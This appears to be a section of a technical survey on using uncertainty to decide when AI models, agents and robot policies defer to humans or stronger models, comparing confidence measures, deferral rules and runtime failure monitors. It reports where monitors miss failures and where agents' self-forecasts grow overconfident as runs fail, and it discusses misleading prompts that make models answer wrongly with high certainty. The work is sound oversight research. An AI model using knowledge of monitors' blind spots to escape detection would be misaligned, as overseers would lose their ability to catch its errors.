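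Irrelevant context can also make answers vary. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), models rated the morality of actions from −10 to 10 in batches of ten. Ratings of the same item varied with the other items in the batch, with a standard deviation of about 2.5, but the averages were still highly reliable. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) crosses 30 paraphrases of each question with four instructions and several sampling settings, one of which has no randomness. This design can separate several of these causes of variation.

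### Why instability falls as confidence rises

Even after these corrections, instability is entangled with confidence itself. A confidence c between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so if m is the average of c, the average of c² is at most m. The variance is the average of c² minus m², and therefore

variance ≤ m − m² = m(1 − m)

When a model is asked for its confidence several times, the mean of its replies limits their standard deviation, which reaches that limit only if every reply is 0 or 1. The limit is 0.40 at a mean of 0.8, about 0.22 at 0.95, and about 0.10 at 0.99. Replies with a high mean therefore can't vary much. Since confident answers are also usually right more often, instability can appear to predict errors even when it adds no information beyond the mean.

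Suppose half of a model's answers have a mean confidence of 0.95 and a spread of 0.02, and the other half have a mean of 0.60 and a spread of 0.15. The means are well calibrated, so 5 percent of the first half and 40 percent of the second are wrong. The spread then detects errors with an AUROC of 0.75, entirely because answers with a lower mean also have a larger spread. Within either half, every answer has the same spread, so the AUROC is 0.5.

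Dividing the variance by m(1 − m), its maximum possible value when the mean confidence is m, adjusts for that limit, but the result may still depend on the mean. If noise shifts the log-odds, log(c / (1 − c)), by similar amounts at every level of confidence, the standard deviation of c is roughly proportional to m(1 − m). The divided variance is then more than three times as high at a mean of 0.80 as at 0.95.

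A fair test checks whether, among answers with the same mean confidence, the less stable ones are wrong more often. The mean has to come from the same repeated requests used to measure stability, because averaging several requests may by itself rank answers better than one request does. Even if instability passed this test, Hoarau's argument about vacuity would apply to it too, implying that the mean confidences were miscalibrated.

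### How far confidence moves in practice

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence on eleven language models. They reworded the instruction in ten ways while keeping the question fixed, removed sampling randomness, and compared only the prompts that led to equivalent answers. This separates changes in confidence from changes in the answer. They also measured sensitivity, which is how much confidence differs between answers with different meanings.

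The table gives averages over the models for PopQA, a set of factual questions. The spread is the average standard deviation across prompts, and the calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Source of confidence | Spread across prompts | Sensitivity | Calibration error | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated by the model | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
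| Classifier that reads only the question | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Probability of "True" when the model checks its answer | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Classifier that also reads the answer | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.88 |

The stated number was the most stable of these estimates but the worst calibrated and the worst at detecting errors, while the least stable estimate was the best at detecting them. A more stable estimate is therefore not necessarily a better one. Because this comparison is between methods, it doesn't show whether a single method's answers tend to be wrong when its confidence is unstable.

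Xia and colleagues showed the same thing in a simulation. An estimator that bases its confidence only on the difficulty of each question, ignoring the answer, has an AUROC of 0.83. Its confidence is the same for every answer to a given question, so its instability is always zero and can't help decide when to defer. They recommend sensitivity for systems that pass hard cases to a stronger model, because confidence in these systems needs to fall when the answer changes to a worse one.

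Small average changes in confidence can still change decisions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) took 99 trivia answers from each of two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked for the probability that each fixed answer was correct. They then asked again, once with a paraphrase and once for the probability that the answer was incorrect. Confidence moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4 and 9 of the 99 answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, so a system that deferred below 0.8 would have treated those answers differently because of the wording alone.

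Meyer and colleagues don't report whether confidence changed more on wrong answers, and the eight or nine errors per model were hardly enough to tell. Some of the change in Sonnet's confidence is also sampling noise, because they could not set the temperature on its service.

A model's stated confidence can stay about the same when it is requested in a different format and still be far too high. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) studied five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters using five versions of each task prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal changed this gap by less than 10 points in four of the five models. These are averages over many questions, so larger changes on individual questions could cancel out.

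Under one wording, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in only 0.2 percent of its replies on a sentiment test, although it usually gave one under other wordings. An operator who drops unreadable replies before computing the spread would miss this failure, so it is safer to treat a missing number as a reason to defer, regardless of the spread.

Many small models report confidence that barely changes when the question is asked again. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models of 3 to 9 billion parameters report close to the maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time when asked for a percentage, whether their answers are right or wrong. With confidence this high, the variance bound keeps the spread near zero for almost every answer.

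### How a model arrives at a stated confidence

Rewording the question may test a model's judgement or only the way the model reports it, depending on when the model forms that judgement. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, investigated this mainly in Gemma 3 27B by changing the network's activations at chosen points in the text. When they pushed the activations in a "high confidence" direction at the line break just after the answer, the model later stated higher confidence. The same push one token later had no effect. When they copied the line break's activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell.

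They conclude that the model automatically evaluates its answer, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when asked. A language model processes text in order, so a confidence question that comes after the answer can't change what is already stored. If so, rewording only that question, as Meyer and colleagues did, would mostly test how the model retrieves its evaluation. To test the evaluation, an operator would need to vary the text before the answer. This account may be incomplete, since other routes through the network could also contribute to the reported confidence.

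In the same study, Gemma rated its confidence in two runs, and the ratings correlated at 0.63, so one set accounts for about 40 percent of the variance in the other. The model chose its most likely output both times, so the 0.63 reflects differences in the prompts' format and context rather than sampling noise. In one run, the model answered and rated its confidence in a single reply, with the rating instructions at the start. In the other, it received its earlier answer and rated that. The model had to choose among ten confidence classes, and this rounding lowers the correlation somewhat.

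If the two ratings are equally good measures of the same judgement, the standard Spearman–Brown formula implies that averaging them would raise the reliability from 0.63 to 0.77. So asking twice may be worthwhile even if the operator ignores the difference between the ratings.

Stated confidence was also largely separate from token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variance in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38 percent. The two kinds of confidence are therefore different measurements, and an operator shouldn't count a gap between them as instability in either.

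### What ordinary confidence already explains

A new deferral signal has to add something to confidence from a single request, which already explains much of how models behave when they can abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 questions with four options and recorded the calibrated probability of its choice. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The model's confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second about ten times as strongly as any alternative they tried, including the question's topic and how much relevant outside text they could retrieve.

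One alternative was a difficulty score based on how often GPT-4o answered a question correctly across 20 requests, with the options in a different order each time. This score added almost nothing once the analysis included confidence from a single request (p = 0.053). However, it measures average accuracy, and a measure of spread could behave differently.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, researchers pushed the activations of Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. The model abstained 66.5 percent of the time at one extreme and 7.0 percent at the other. About two thirds of the effect came from confidence shifting between the real options and the option to abstain, and about a quarter came from a change in how much confidence the model required before answering.

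In one of their results, the probabilities of the four options changed less between the two rounds on questions that GPT-4o went on to answer than on those where it abstained. One would expect this if instability indicated doubt. But GPT-4o was also more confident on the questions it answered, so the variance bound could produce the same pattern. Adding an option to abstain is also a relevant change to the question.

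The study gives stronger evidence about what leads models to abstain than about whether abstaining helps. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1 percent, compared with 63.7 percent when it had to answer every question. Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even though it was worse than calibrated probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Similarly, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that whether the model later committed to an answer explained up to 43 percent of the variance in stated confidence, while correctness explained at most 6 percent. Stated confidence that stays the same when the question is asked again may therefore show only that the model is strongly inclined to answer.

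### Direct tests are scarce

No published study seems to have measured the spread of a model's confidence in a fixed answer and tested whether that spread predicts errors among answers with equal mean confidence. Nor does any seem to have compared the selective risk from using the spread with that from using mean confidence over the same requests and that from using semantic entropy. The closest studies test slightly different things.

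Yang and colleagues built confidence ranges from five repeated requests and compared them with a single stated confidence, with mixed results. A single confidence is a weaker baseline than the mean of the five, so even the small gain for GPT-5 may come from asking more often rather than from the ranges.

*Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) inserts a phrase that expresses uncertainty into the prompt and measures how much the answer's log-probability changes. The change was larger for some wrong answers than for right ones. A phrase that expressed certainty produced similar changes for right and wrong answers, so the useful signal came from the hint of doubt rather than from rewording in general. The method works poorly on replies in which the model said it could not answer, because their log-probability hardly changed and sometimes rose.

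Studies of changed answers suggest that entropy from a single request already captures much of the instability. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images. This entropy predicted which answers would change when the question was rephrased, with an AUROC of 0.823. Deferring the 20 percent of cases with the highest entropy cut the error rate from 8.6 to 3.3 percent and the share of answers that changed from 12.1 to 5.7 percent.

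*AURA* (2026) compared entropy with agreement between different crops of the same image as error signals on microscope images of bacteria. Entropy had the best overall AUROC for errors, at 0.821. But the images that crop agreement flagged had 3.83 times the average error rate, compared with 3.27 times for entropy, so an operator who can defer only a few images might prefer crop agreement.

The closest thing to a test at matched confidence used entropy, a first-order signal. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) considered only answers with an average confidence of at least 0.95, from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Entropy still detected errors with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732, but abstaining on a fifth of the answers raised accuracy by only 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points. Instability would have to beat those figures to be useful among confident answers, where a deferral system most needs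 help.

Any such test must also control the prompt closely. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that small changes in a prompt's examples or in the sampling settings can outweigh the effects researchers want to measure.

Semantic entropy is the natural baseline because it also needs repeated requests. It is a first-order signal because it measures the entropy of one distribution over meanings. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested it on four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. On TriviaQA, its AUROC for errors ranged from 0.752 to 0.884.

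Cruder measures of changing answers can do worse than asking the model to state its confidence as a number. In the trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues, agreement between the original answer and three further answers had AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, compared with 0.956 and 0.937 for confidence stated along with the answer. Agreement was at a disadvantage because three samples allow only four possible scores.

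### Stable and wrong

A model that has learned something false can repeat it every time with the same high confidence. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) separates these consistent errors from those that appear or disappear when the question is reworded, and leaves the consistent ones to tests of correctness rather than stability. A deferral system has to handle both kinds. In Meyer and colleagues' data, all three further samples agreed with four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight.

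These errors limit how far selective risk can be reduced. If a model gives the same answer every time on 40 percent of questions, all of those questions have a semantic entropy of zero. If 15 percent of those answers are wrong, no entropy threshold can be expected to bring the error rate below 15 percent, because entropy can't distinguish between the tied cases. Phillips and colleagues observed this kind of limit with Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, where entropy-based signals could not bring the error rate down to 15 percent at any useful coverage. Instability has the same weakness when confidence stays the same each time a question is asked.

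Changing the irrelevant context around a question can expose some answers that are consistent but wrong. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes prompts, such as one written in the voice of a child with a school project, that led models to give wrong answers with high certainty even though they had the knowledge to answer correctly. The paper measured certainty by both token probability and semantic entropy, so repeating one of these prompts would not have revealed the error, but comparing the answer with the one given to a plain version of the question might have.

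Results under stronger pressure are harder to interpret. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8 percent. The model's answers were not robust, even though they had been perfectly consistent. But agreement among several apparent peers is some evidence, so some revision may be reasonable. The result also can't show that fragile answers tend to be wrong, because every original answer was correct.

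Xu and colleagues could partly predict which answers would survive by asking the model roughly eight related questions about each fact. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points where the model did well on the related questions and by 28.8 points where it did badly. Calculating their score requires knowing the correct answers to all of those questions, which an operator deciding whether to defer doesn't normally have.

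As a more practical remedy, Phillips and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, using questions with known answers, to predict whether the model would be right. Among questions with zero semantic entropy, the classifier often assigned higher risk to the wrong answers. Combining it with entropy generally lowered the error rate for a given share of questions answered. The gain came from a better first-order estimate of the chance of error, and it depends on having labelled questions that resemble the ones the system will face.

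## Stopping in the middle of a task

An agent that browses the web, edits files or moves a robot arm makes many decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation for the next. Small chances of error add up. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1 percent chance of a fatal mistake, the agent gets through all of them only 61 percent of the time.

Real errors cluster in the same runs rather than occurring independently. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured this on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent finds and moves objects by typing commands. They counted a step as correct if it took the agent no further from its goal. For an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the individual steps gave a 49 percent chance of 20 correct steps in a row, but the true figure was 62 percent. Over 50 steps, the figures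 were 14 and 27 percent. A system that multiplies its confidence in each step will therefore tend to underestimate its chance of completing a long task without a mistake, even if each of those confidences is accurate.

In runs that contained a mistake, the first one often came early, about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models' confidence in that action was about 0.85. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, yet only 10 percent of the runs succeeded for Qwen and 8 percent for Llama, compared with 51 and 32 percent of all runs. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agent used to undo the damage, since each run was limited to 50. Harder tasks probably also lead to more mistakes, which would explain part of the gap.

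Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids such actions by planning for the worst plausible world. Practical systems instead rely on a warning signal, which is useful only while someone can still repair the damage.

### Deferral as an optimal-stopping problem

An optimal-stopping problem is a repeated choice between ending a process now and letting it run a little longer. For deferral, let hₜ be everything the agent has seen and done up to step t. Let D(hₜ) be the expected loss from handing over now, including the cost of asking, and let V(hₜ) be the lowest expected loss that any policy can achieve from that point. Then

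V(hₜ) = min{ D(hₜ), E[V(hₜ₊₁) | hₜ] }

The second term is the expected loss from taking one more step and then choosing again. The agent should hand over when D(hₜ) is smaller than this term. At the end of the task, V is the loss from the result. Mozannar and Sontag's rule for single cases compares the model with the helper, and this rule also compares asking now with asking later.

Suppose an agent is clearing out old files and has a 20 percent chance of having misunderstood its instructions. A misunderstanding that nobody corrects causes a loss of 1. A reviewer who takes over now would certainly correct it, but asking causes a loss of 0.10. The expected loss is 0.20 if the agent never asks and 0.10 if it asks now, so asking now is better.

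The agent could also take one more step and look at the result. It has a 90 percent chance of seeing something odd if it has misunderstood, and a 10 percent chance if it has not. If it asks only when it sees something odd, it asks 26 percent of the time, for an average loss of 0.026, and overlooks a misunderstanding 2 percent of the time. If the extra step is reversible, the total expected loss is 0.046, less than half that of asking now.

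If the extra step deletes files for good, the reviewer may arrive too late. Let ρ be the share of misunderstandings that the reviewer can still repair after it. The expected loss from waiting becomes

0.046 + 0.18 · (1 − ρ)

which is below 0.10 only if ρ is above 0.70. The chance of failure is 20 percent throughout, but the agent should wait if most of the damage is repairable and ask at once if it isn't. Lin and colleagues make this point with a quantity called the intervention advantage, from a 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues. It is the expected benefit of a particular intervention compared with continuing. Two runs with the same chance of failure can have very different intervention advantages.

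Waiting helped here because the doubt came from ignorance, which the next observation could reduce, as in the earlier batch of similar folders. Disagreement among forecasts can therefore be a reason to continue if the next step is reversible, but a reason to stop if it is irreversible. A system that uses a single threshold on disagreement would respond the same way in both cases.

### Passing steps to a larger model

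*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) builds an agent from a cheap language model and an expensive one. At each step, the cheap model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. If its uncertainty about the action exceeds a threshold, the expensive model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. The cheap model takes over again at the next step.

They first looked for a good signal, using 2,411 steps that the cheap model Qwen3-80B took in ALFWorld. Three signals use only the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of its chosen action. With an action of L tokens, they are

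sequence score = −Σ log p(token)

perplexity score = −(1/L) Σ log p(token)

mean token entropy = (1/L) Σ H(distribution over the next token)

The AUROCs for wrong steps were 0.704, 0.684 and 0.710. Twelve other signals, which required several samples from the same model, had AUROCs of 0.545 to 0.671, including 0.665 for semantic entropy. The same token measures had lower AUROCs, from 0.596 to 0.682, when applied to the model's reasoning instead of its action.

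All of these signals are first-order, even those that use repeated samples. The comparison shows that first-order signals can beat others that require more computation, but it included no ensemble, evidential network or credal set, so how a second-order signal would have done remains unknown.

The labels are also uncertain. ALFWorld doesn't mark individual steps as right or wrong, so another language model, GPT-5.2, judged them and labelled 856 incorrect. It was told to accept any sensible search and to reject steps that repeated earlier ones or wandered. An AUROC near 0.7 may therefore partly reflect how well token probabilities detect repetition and wandering. GPT-5.2 was also one of the expensive models in the later tests.

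Piatrashyn and colleagues then set the threshold so that the expensive model would take about five steps per run. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-80B with GPT-5.2 as the expensive model, based on 400 runs in ALFWorld and 200 in MiniGrid. In MiniGrid, the agent must find a key and open a door on a grid.

| Who chooses the actions | ALFWorld | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 68.3% | 85.5% |
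| Expensive model on random steps | 77.0% | 93.0% |
| Expensive model when perplexity is high | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| Expensive model only | 78.3% | 99.0% |

In ALFWorld, the combined system matched the expensive model while using it for about 15 percent as many steps, at a total cost of $16 instead of $45. But handing over random steps gave about 70 percent of that improvement. Using perplexity to choose the steps added 3.8 percentage points, only a little more than the sampling error of the comparison. In MiniGrid, deferring based on perplexity took fewer steps from the expensive model than deferring at random (697 against 892), which is better evidence that perplexity is useful for choosing when to defer.

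The timing of the handovers in ALFWorld was less encouraging. Most came late in a run, because the smaller model became less certain as a failing attempt went on. A late handover does little harm in a simulation where the larger model can still find the right object, but it wouldn't help if an agent had already sent the wrong email.

### Vote entropy in web agents

An agent can also use uncertainty to decide when to think harder. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) had a model propose several actions at each step on a website and grouped the proposals that meant the same thing. If the proposals mostly agreed, the agent took the most popular one. Otherwise, the same model, called again as an "arbiter", compared the options and chose one.

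The measure of agreement was either the entropy of the votes or the gap in votes between the two most popular actions. With five votes and natural logarithms, a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.50 and a three-to-two split has an entropy of 0.67. With an entropy threshold of 0.7, which worked best on one of the benchmarks, the system would then call the arbiter only when the votes were spread over at least three actions.

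| Method | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal per step | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| Majority of five | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| Arbiter at every step | 42.8% | 27.4% |
| Arbiter when vote entropy is high | 45.5% | 32.0% |
| Arbiter when the gap is small | 47.9% | 30.0% |

The last two rows use the best threshold for each benchmark, so their results are somewhat optimistic. Lee and colleagues estimate that choosing the threshold on a tenth of the tasks would lower the scores by at most 1.1 points. The 11.8-point gain over majority voting on Online-Mind2Web also overstates the benefit, because voting did worse there than taking a single proposal.

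Calling the arbiter at every step was worse than calling it selectively, because it sometimes overruled a majority that was right. The success rate was 35.0 percent on tasks where it overruled a strong majority at least once and 46.9 percent on the rest. This comparison could exaggerate the harm, because longer tasks are harder and also give the arbiter more chances to overrule a strong majority. Comparing the two methods at different levels of entropy is more convincing. The arbiter lowered the success rate by 4.4 points on tasks with low average entropy and raised it by 4 to 6 points on tasks with higher entropy.

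This comes close to directly measuring the intervention advantage, which most studies of uncertainty in agents leave out. The signal is again first-order. The arbiter has no information that the agent lacks, so the improvement must come from comparing the options side by side.

### Stated confidence and the step number

A monitor can also prompt the agent at every step to estimate its chance of completing the task. Lin and colleagues compared these estimates with a baseline, a logistic regression that uses only the number of steps taken and was trained on other runs with known outcomes. They also tested the product of the agent's confidence scores for each step so far.

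The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether a run succeeds, with all steps of all runs pooled. HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article, and the agent had at most six steps to search and answer.

| Agent and task | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |
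| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |

In ALFWorld, the step number was clearly better than the agent's own forecast. On HotpotQA with Qwen2.5-32B, the difference was too small to be reliable. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked its HotpotQA runs better than the step number did, but it was overconfident at every step and its probabilities were much less accurate than the baseline's.

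The step number predicts failure well in ALFWorld because successful runs end early, while failing ones continue towards the limit of 50 steps. An agent still working at step 45 will probably fail. But this baseline gives every run the same score at step 5, so an operator can't use it to tell which of two new runs needs help. Another signal could predict failure less accurately in the pooled data and still be more useful for early warning.

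Pooling may also explain why Llama's AUROC is far below 0.5, the score for guessing. Llama overestimated its chance of success by an average of 30 percentage points in the first ten steps and 83 points in the last ten. Since only 32 percent of its runs succeeded, its average forecast must have risen from roughly 60 percent to at least 83 percent while the true chance fell. That trend alone would push the pooled AUROC below 0.5, even if the forecasts at any given step were no better or worse than guessing. Calculating the AUROC separately for each step would show whether pooling is the cause.

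The rising forecast is itself a serious problem for an operator, because a rule that deferred when the agent's stated chance of success fell below a fixed threshold would become less likely to stop the agent as its prospects got worse. The agents were overconfident late in the run in all four combinations of model and task.

### Monitors that compare a robot's successive plans

Many robots now learn from human demonstrations with a generative policy, a network that draws movements at random from a learned distribution. Randomness is useful because people perform the same task in different ways, but it also makes the variance of the planned movements a poor warning signal. If a robot is equally likely to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the variance is high even though either route would work.

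Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a monitor called STAC, for statistical measures of temporal action consistency. The robot plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap in time. STAC works as follows:

1. At each planning step, draw many plans from the policy instead of one.
2. Measure the statistical distance between the old and new distributions over the movements that both sets of plans cover.
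3. Add up these distances from the start of the run.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

A robot that keeps switching between left and right soon builds up a high total, while one that settles on either route does not.

The threshold is set using the final totals of successful runs. If it is the 95th percentile of those totals, at most about 5 percent of new successful runs will set off a false alarm, provided they resemble the old ones. Setting the threshold for whole runs rather than single steps matters because an alarm with a 1 percent false-alarm rate at each step would interrupt 39 percent of 50-step runs if false alarms were independent.

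In a simulation where two robots close a box, STAC classified 96 percent of runs correctly, compared with 72 percent for the variance of the planned movements. STAC detected 99 percent of failures, while the variance detected only 26 percent. Both raised few false alarms. When the boxes had unfamiliar sizes, STAC raised the alarm after an average of 14.7 seconds, compared with 17.3 for the variance.

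Some of the other monitors measured how much the camera images differed from those of earlier successful runs. When the boxes were unfamiliar, these monitors raised an alarm on every successful run. The robot could handle many boxes it had never seen, so novelty alone was a bad reason to stop it.

STAC, by contrast, can miss failures in which the robot acts consistently, such as confidently placing an object in the wrong spot. It caught only 44 percent of failures in tests where most were of this kind. The world models that all failed to account for the slippery floor had a similar weakness. Agia adds a vision-language model that uses the video to check whether the task is progressing. This raised detection to 93 percent but also raised false alarms by 7 percentage points. The video check is slow, and Agia notes that the combined system detects failures as they happen rather than predicting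 them.

### Unfamiliar observations combined with action entropy

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that raises an alarm only if two warnings coincide. One warning indicates that the robot's observations are unfamiliar. For this warning, the researchers train a network to imitate the output of a fixed random network on observations from successful runs. The trained network imitates well on similar observations and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures how unfamiliar an observation is.

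The other warning is high entropy in the planned movements. FIPER draws many plans, sorts their positions into bins and computes the entropy of the bins. Two narrow clusters of equal size, one to the left of an obstacle and one to the right, have an entropy of about one bit no matter how far apart they are. Plans scattered over many bins have a much higher entropy. Using entropy therefore avoids the problem Agia found with variance.

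Both scores are sums over a short window of recent steps. The table gives averages over three simulated and two real tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs with no alarm. For failures that the monitor caught, the table also gives the time of the first alarm as a fraction of the time limit.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | First alarm |
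|---|---|---|
| STAC | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Unfamiliar observations only | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Action entropy only | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| FIPER (both required) | 0.78 | 0.30 |

Action entropy, a first-order signal, accounts for most of FIPER's performance. Also requiring the observation to be unfamiliar raised balanced accuracy by four points and delayed the alarm slightly.

FIPER caught 91 percent of failures but interrupted about 35 percent of successful runs. A stricter threshold cut false alarms to 16 percent, but detection fell to 72 percent and the average alarm came later, at 47 percent of the time limit instead of 30. Letting either warning set off the alarm at the original threshold interrupted 95 percent of successful runs. Römer and colleagues suggest a version with a stricter threshold for robots that could injure people, where missing a failure is worse than stopping needlessly.

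They chose each monitor's window length and threshold type based on its performance on the same five tasks, so all the monitors would probably score lower on a new task.

### Monitors that need only one plan

Sampling dozens of plans at each step takes time, and a robot that waits for its monitor may act on outdated images. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses only the plans that the policy already produces. It computes the mean squared difference between the overlapping parts of the last two plans. It also measures the overall size of the planned movements, because large corrections often come before a failure. A small recurrent network turns the history of these two numbers into a probability of failure.

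Given only the first quarter of each run, ActProbe had an average AUROC of 0.758 over nine combinations of policy, tasks and test conditions. This was 0.046 higher than the best alternative, a network that uses the policy's internal activations. Huang and colleagues also compared ActProbe with their own version of FIPER on one set of simulated kitchen tasks. ActProbe's AUROC was 0.697 to FIPER's 0.670 on familiar tasks, and 0.721 to 0.710 on new ones. This narrow lead is weak evidence about which signal is better, because ActProbe learned from both failed and successful runs, whereas FIPER is designed to work without failed ones.

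On a real humanoid robot with two new tasks, ActProbe was right in only 11 of 24 trials. The monitor that reads activations was right in five, and a single-plan version of STAC was right in one.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) also compares successive plans, but divides the difference by the robot's speed, because a small change matters more during slow, precise work. It combines this with a measure of how far the activations just before the policy's output layer are from those in the training data. Either measure can set off the alarm. The method needs no failed runs and adds 1 to 2 percent to the time for each plan. The alternatives in the test drew 32 samples and were too slow to run live.

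The next table gives results for two robot policies, X-VLA and π0.5, averaged over four groups of simulated tasks. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures the monitor catches, with 1 as a perfect score. Lower detection times are better; they are averaged over thresholds, and a missed failure counts as detected at the end.

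| Signal | X-VLA: area | X-VLA: time | π0.5: area | π0.5: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| STAC | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Change between single plans | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Unfamiliar activations | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| VLA-FAIL (either of the last two) | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

No signal was best in every case. STAC identified X-VLA's failures almost perfectly but late, and it was the worst signal for π0.5, where action entropy gave the earliest warnings. An operator could not have predicted this from the signals' definitions and would have to test the monitor on the policy in use. Seligmann and colleagues add that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instructions, because its plans and activations may both look normal.

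### Which of these signals are second-order

Almost none of these signals are second-order in the strict sense. The monitors above don't compare separately trained models, and the published comparisons described here don't include an ensemble of policies.

| Signal | What it measures | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity and token entropy | How spread out one model's choice of action is | First-order |
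| Vote entropy and action entropy | The same, estimated from samples | First-order |
| Stated chance of success | One probability | First-order |
| Change between successive plans | How much a plan shifts after a new observation | Erratic behaviour |
| Novelty of observations or activations | Distance from earlier data | Indirect sign of ignorance |

STAC looks most like an ensemble because it compares distributions, but these are one policy's plans from two moments, and the later plan uses information the earlier one lacked. A robot that sees a person step into its path should change its plan a great deal, and that change doesn't mean either plan was based on doubtful probabilities.

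GroundControl, a monitor for navigation, relies on the shape of the agent's path. A path that doubles back is a sign of erratic behaviour, but the agent may be either lost or searching a building methodically.

VLA-FAIL's activation measure comes closest to being second-order. Seligmann and colleagues point out its relation to the Laplace approximation applied to a network's last layer. Suppose that everything before this layer is fixed and that only its weights are uncertain. For an input with activations f, the variance of the output due to the weights is then proportional to

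fᵀ (F + λI)⁻¹ f

where F is the sum of f fᵀ over the training examples and λ is a small constant. The variance is large in directions where the training data contained little. VLA-FAIL's squared distance has the same form, except that it first subtracts the average activations and uses their covariance in place of F. It leaves out any doubt about the earlier layers.

### How the length of a run inflates scores

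Suppose that successful runs end by step 20 and failed runs continue to a limit of 50 steps. A monitor that adds one to its score at every step gives each failure a final score of 50 and each success a final score of at most 20, so its AUROC is 1. If it raises an alarm when the score exceeds 20, it catches every failure with no false alarms. But it uses no information about the robot beyond how long the run has lasted, and it can't raise an alarm before step 21.

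Any score that accumulates over a run benefits when failed runs last longer than successful ones. Römer and colleagues compared sums over the whole run, which STAC uses, with sums over recent steps. The running total was sometimes more accurate, but it raised alarms much later and did best on tasks where failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones. They conclude that it detects failures mainly by their length. Agia added up the competing monitors' scores in the same way, so STAC's advantage over them may be real even if run length partly explains its accuracy of 96 percent. The EgoOddball audit (2026) also shows that episode length can inflate a monitor's apparent performance.

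Testing only the beginning of each run doesn't necessarily remove the problem. ActProbe takes the highest score in the first quarter of a run, and its inputs include the elapsed time. If the quarter is based on each run's own length, as Huang and colleagues' description suggests, a failed run of 50 steps contributes 12 steps and a successful run of 20 contributes five. The step-counting monitor would again score perfectly. Cutting off all runs at the same step would prevent this.

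The final length of a run can also leak into a baseline. On HotpotQA, 77 percent of the runs that took three steps succeeded, but only 13 percent of those that reached the limit of six did. When Lin and colleagues gave their step-number baseline the final length of each run, its AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645. The final length isn't available to a live monitor, so they recommend baselines that use only the steps taken so far and the step limit.

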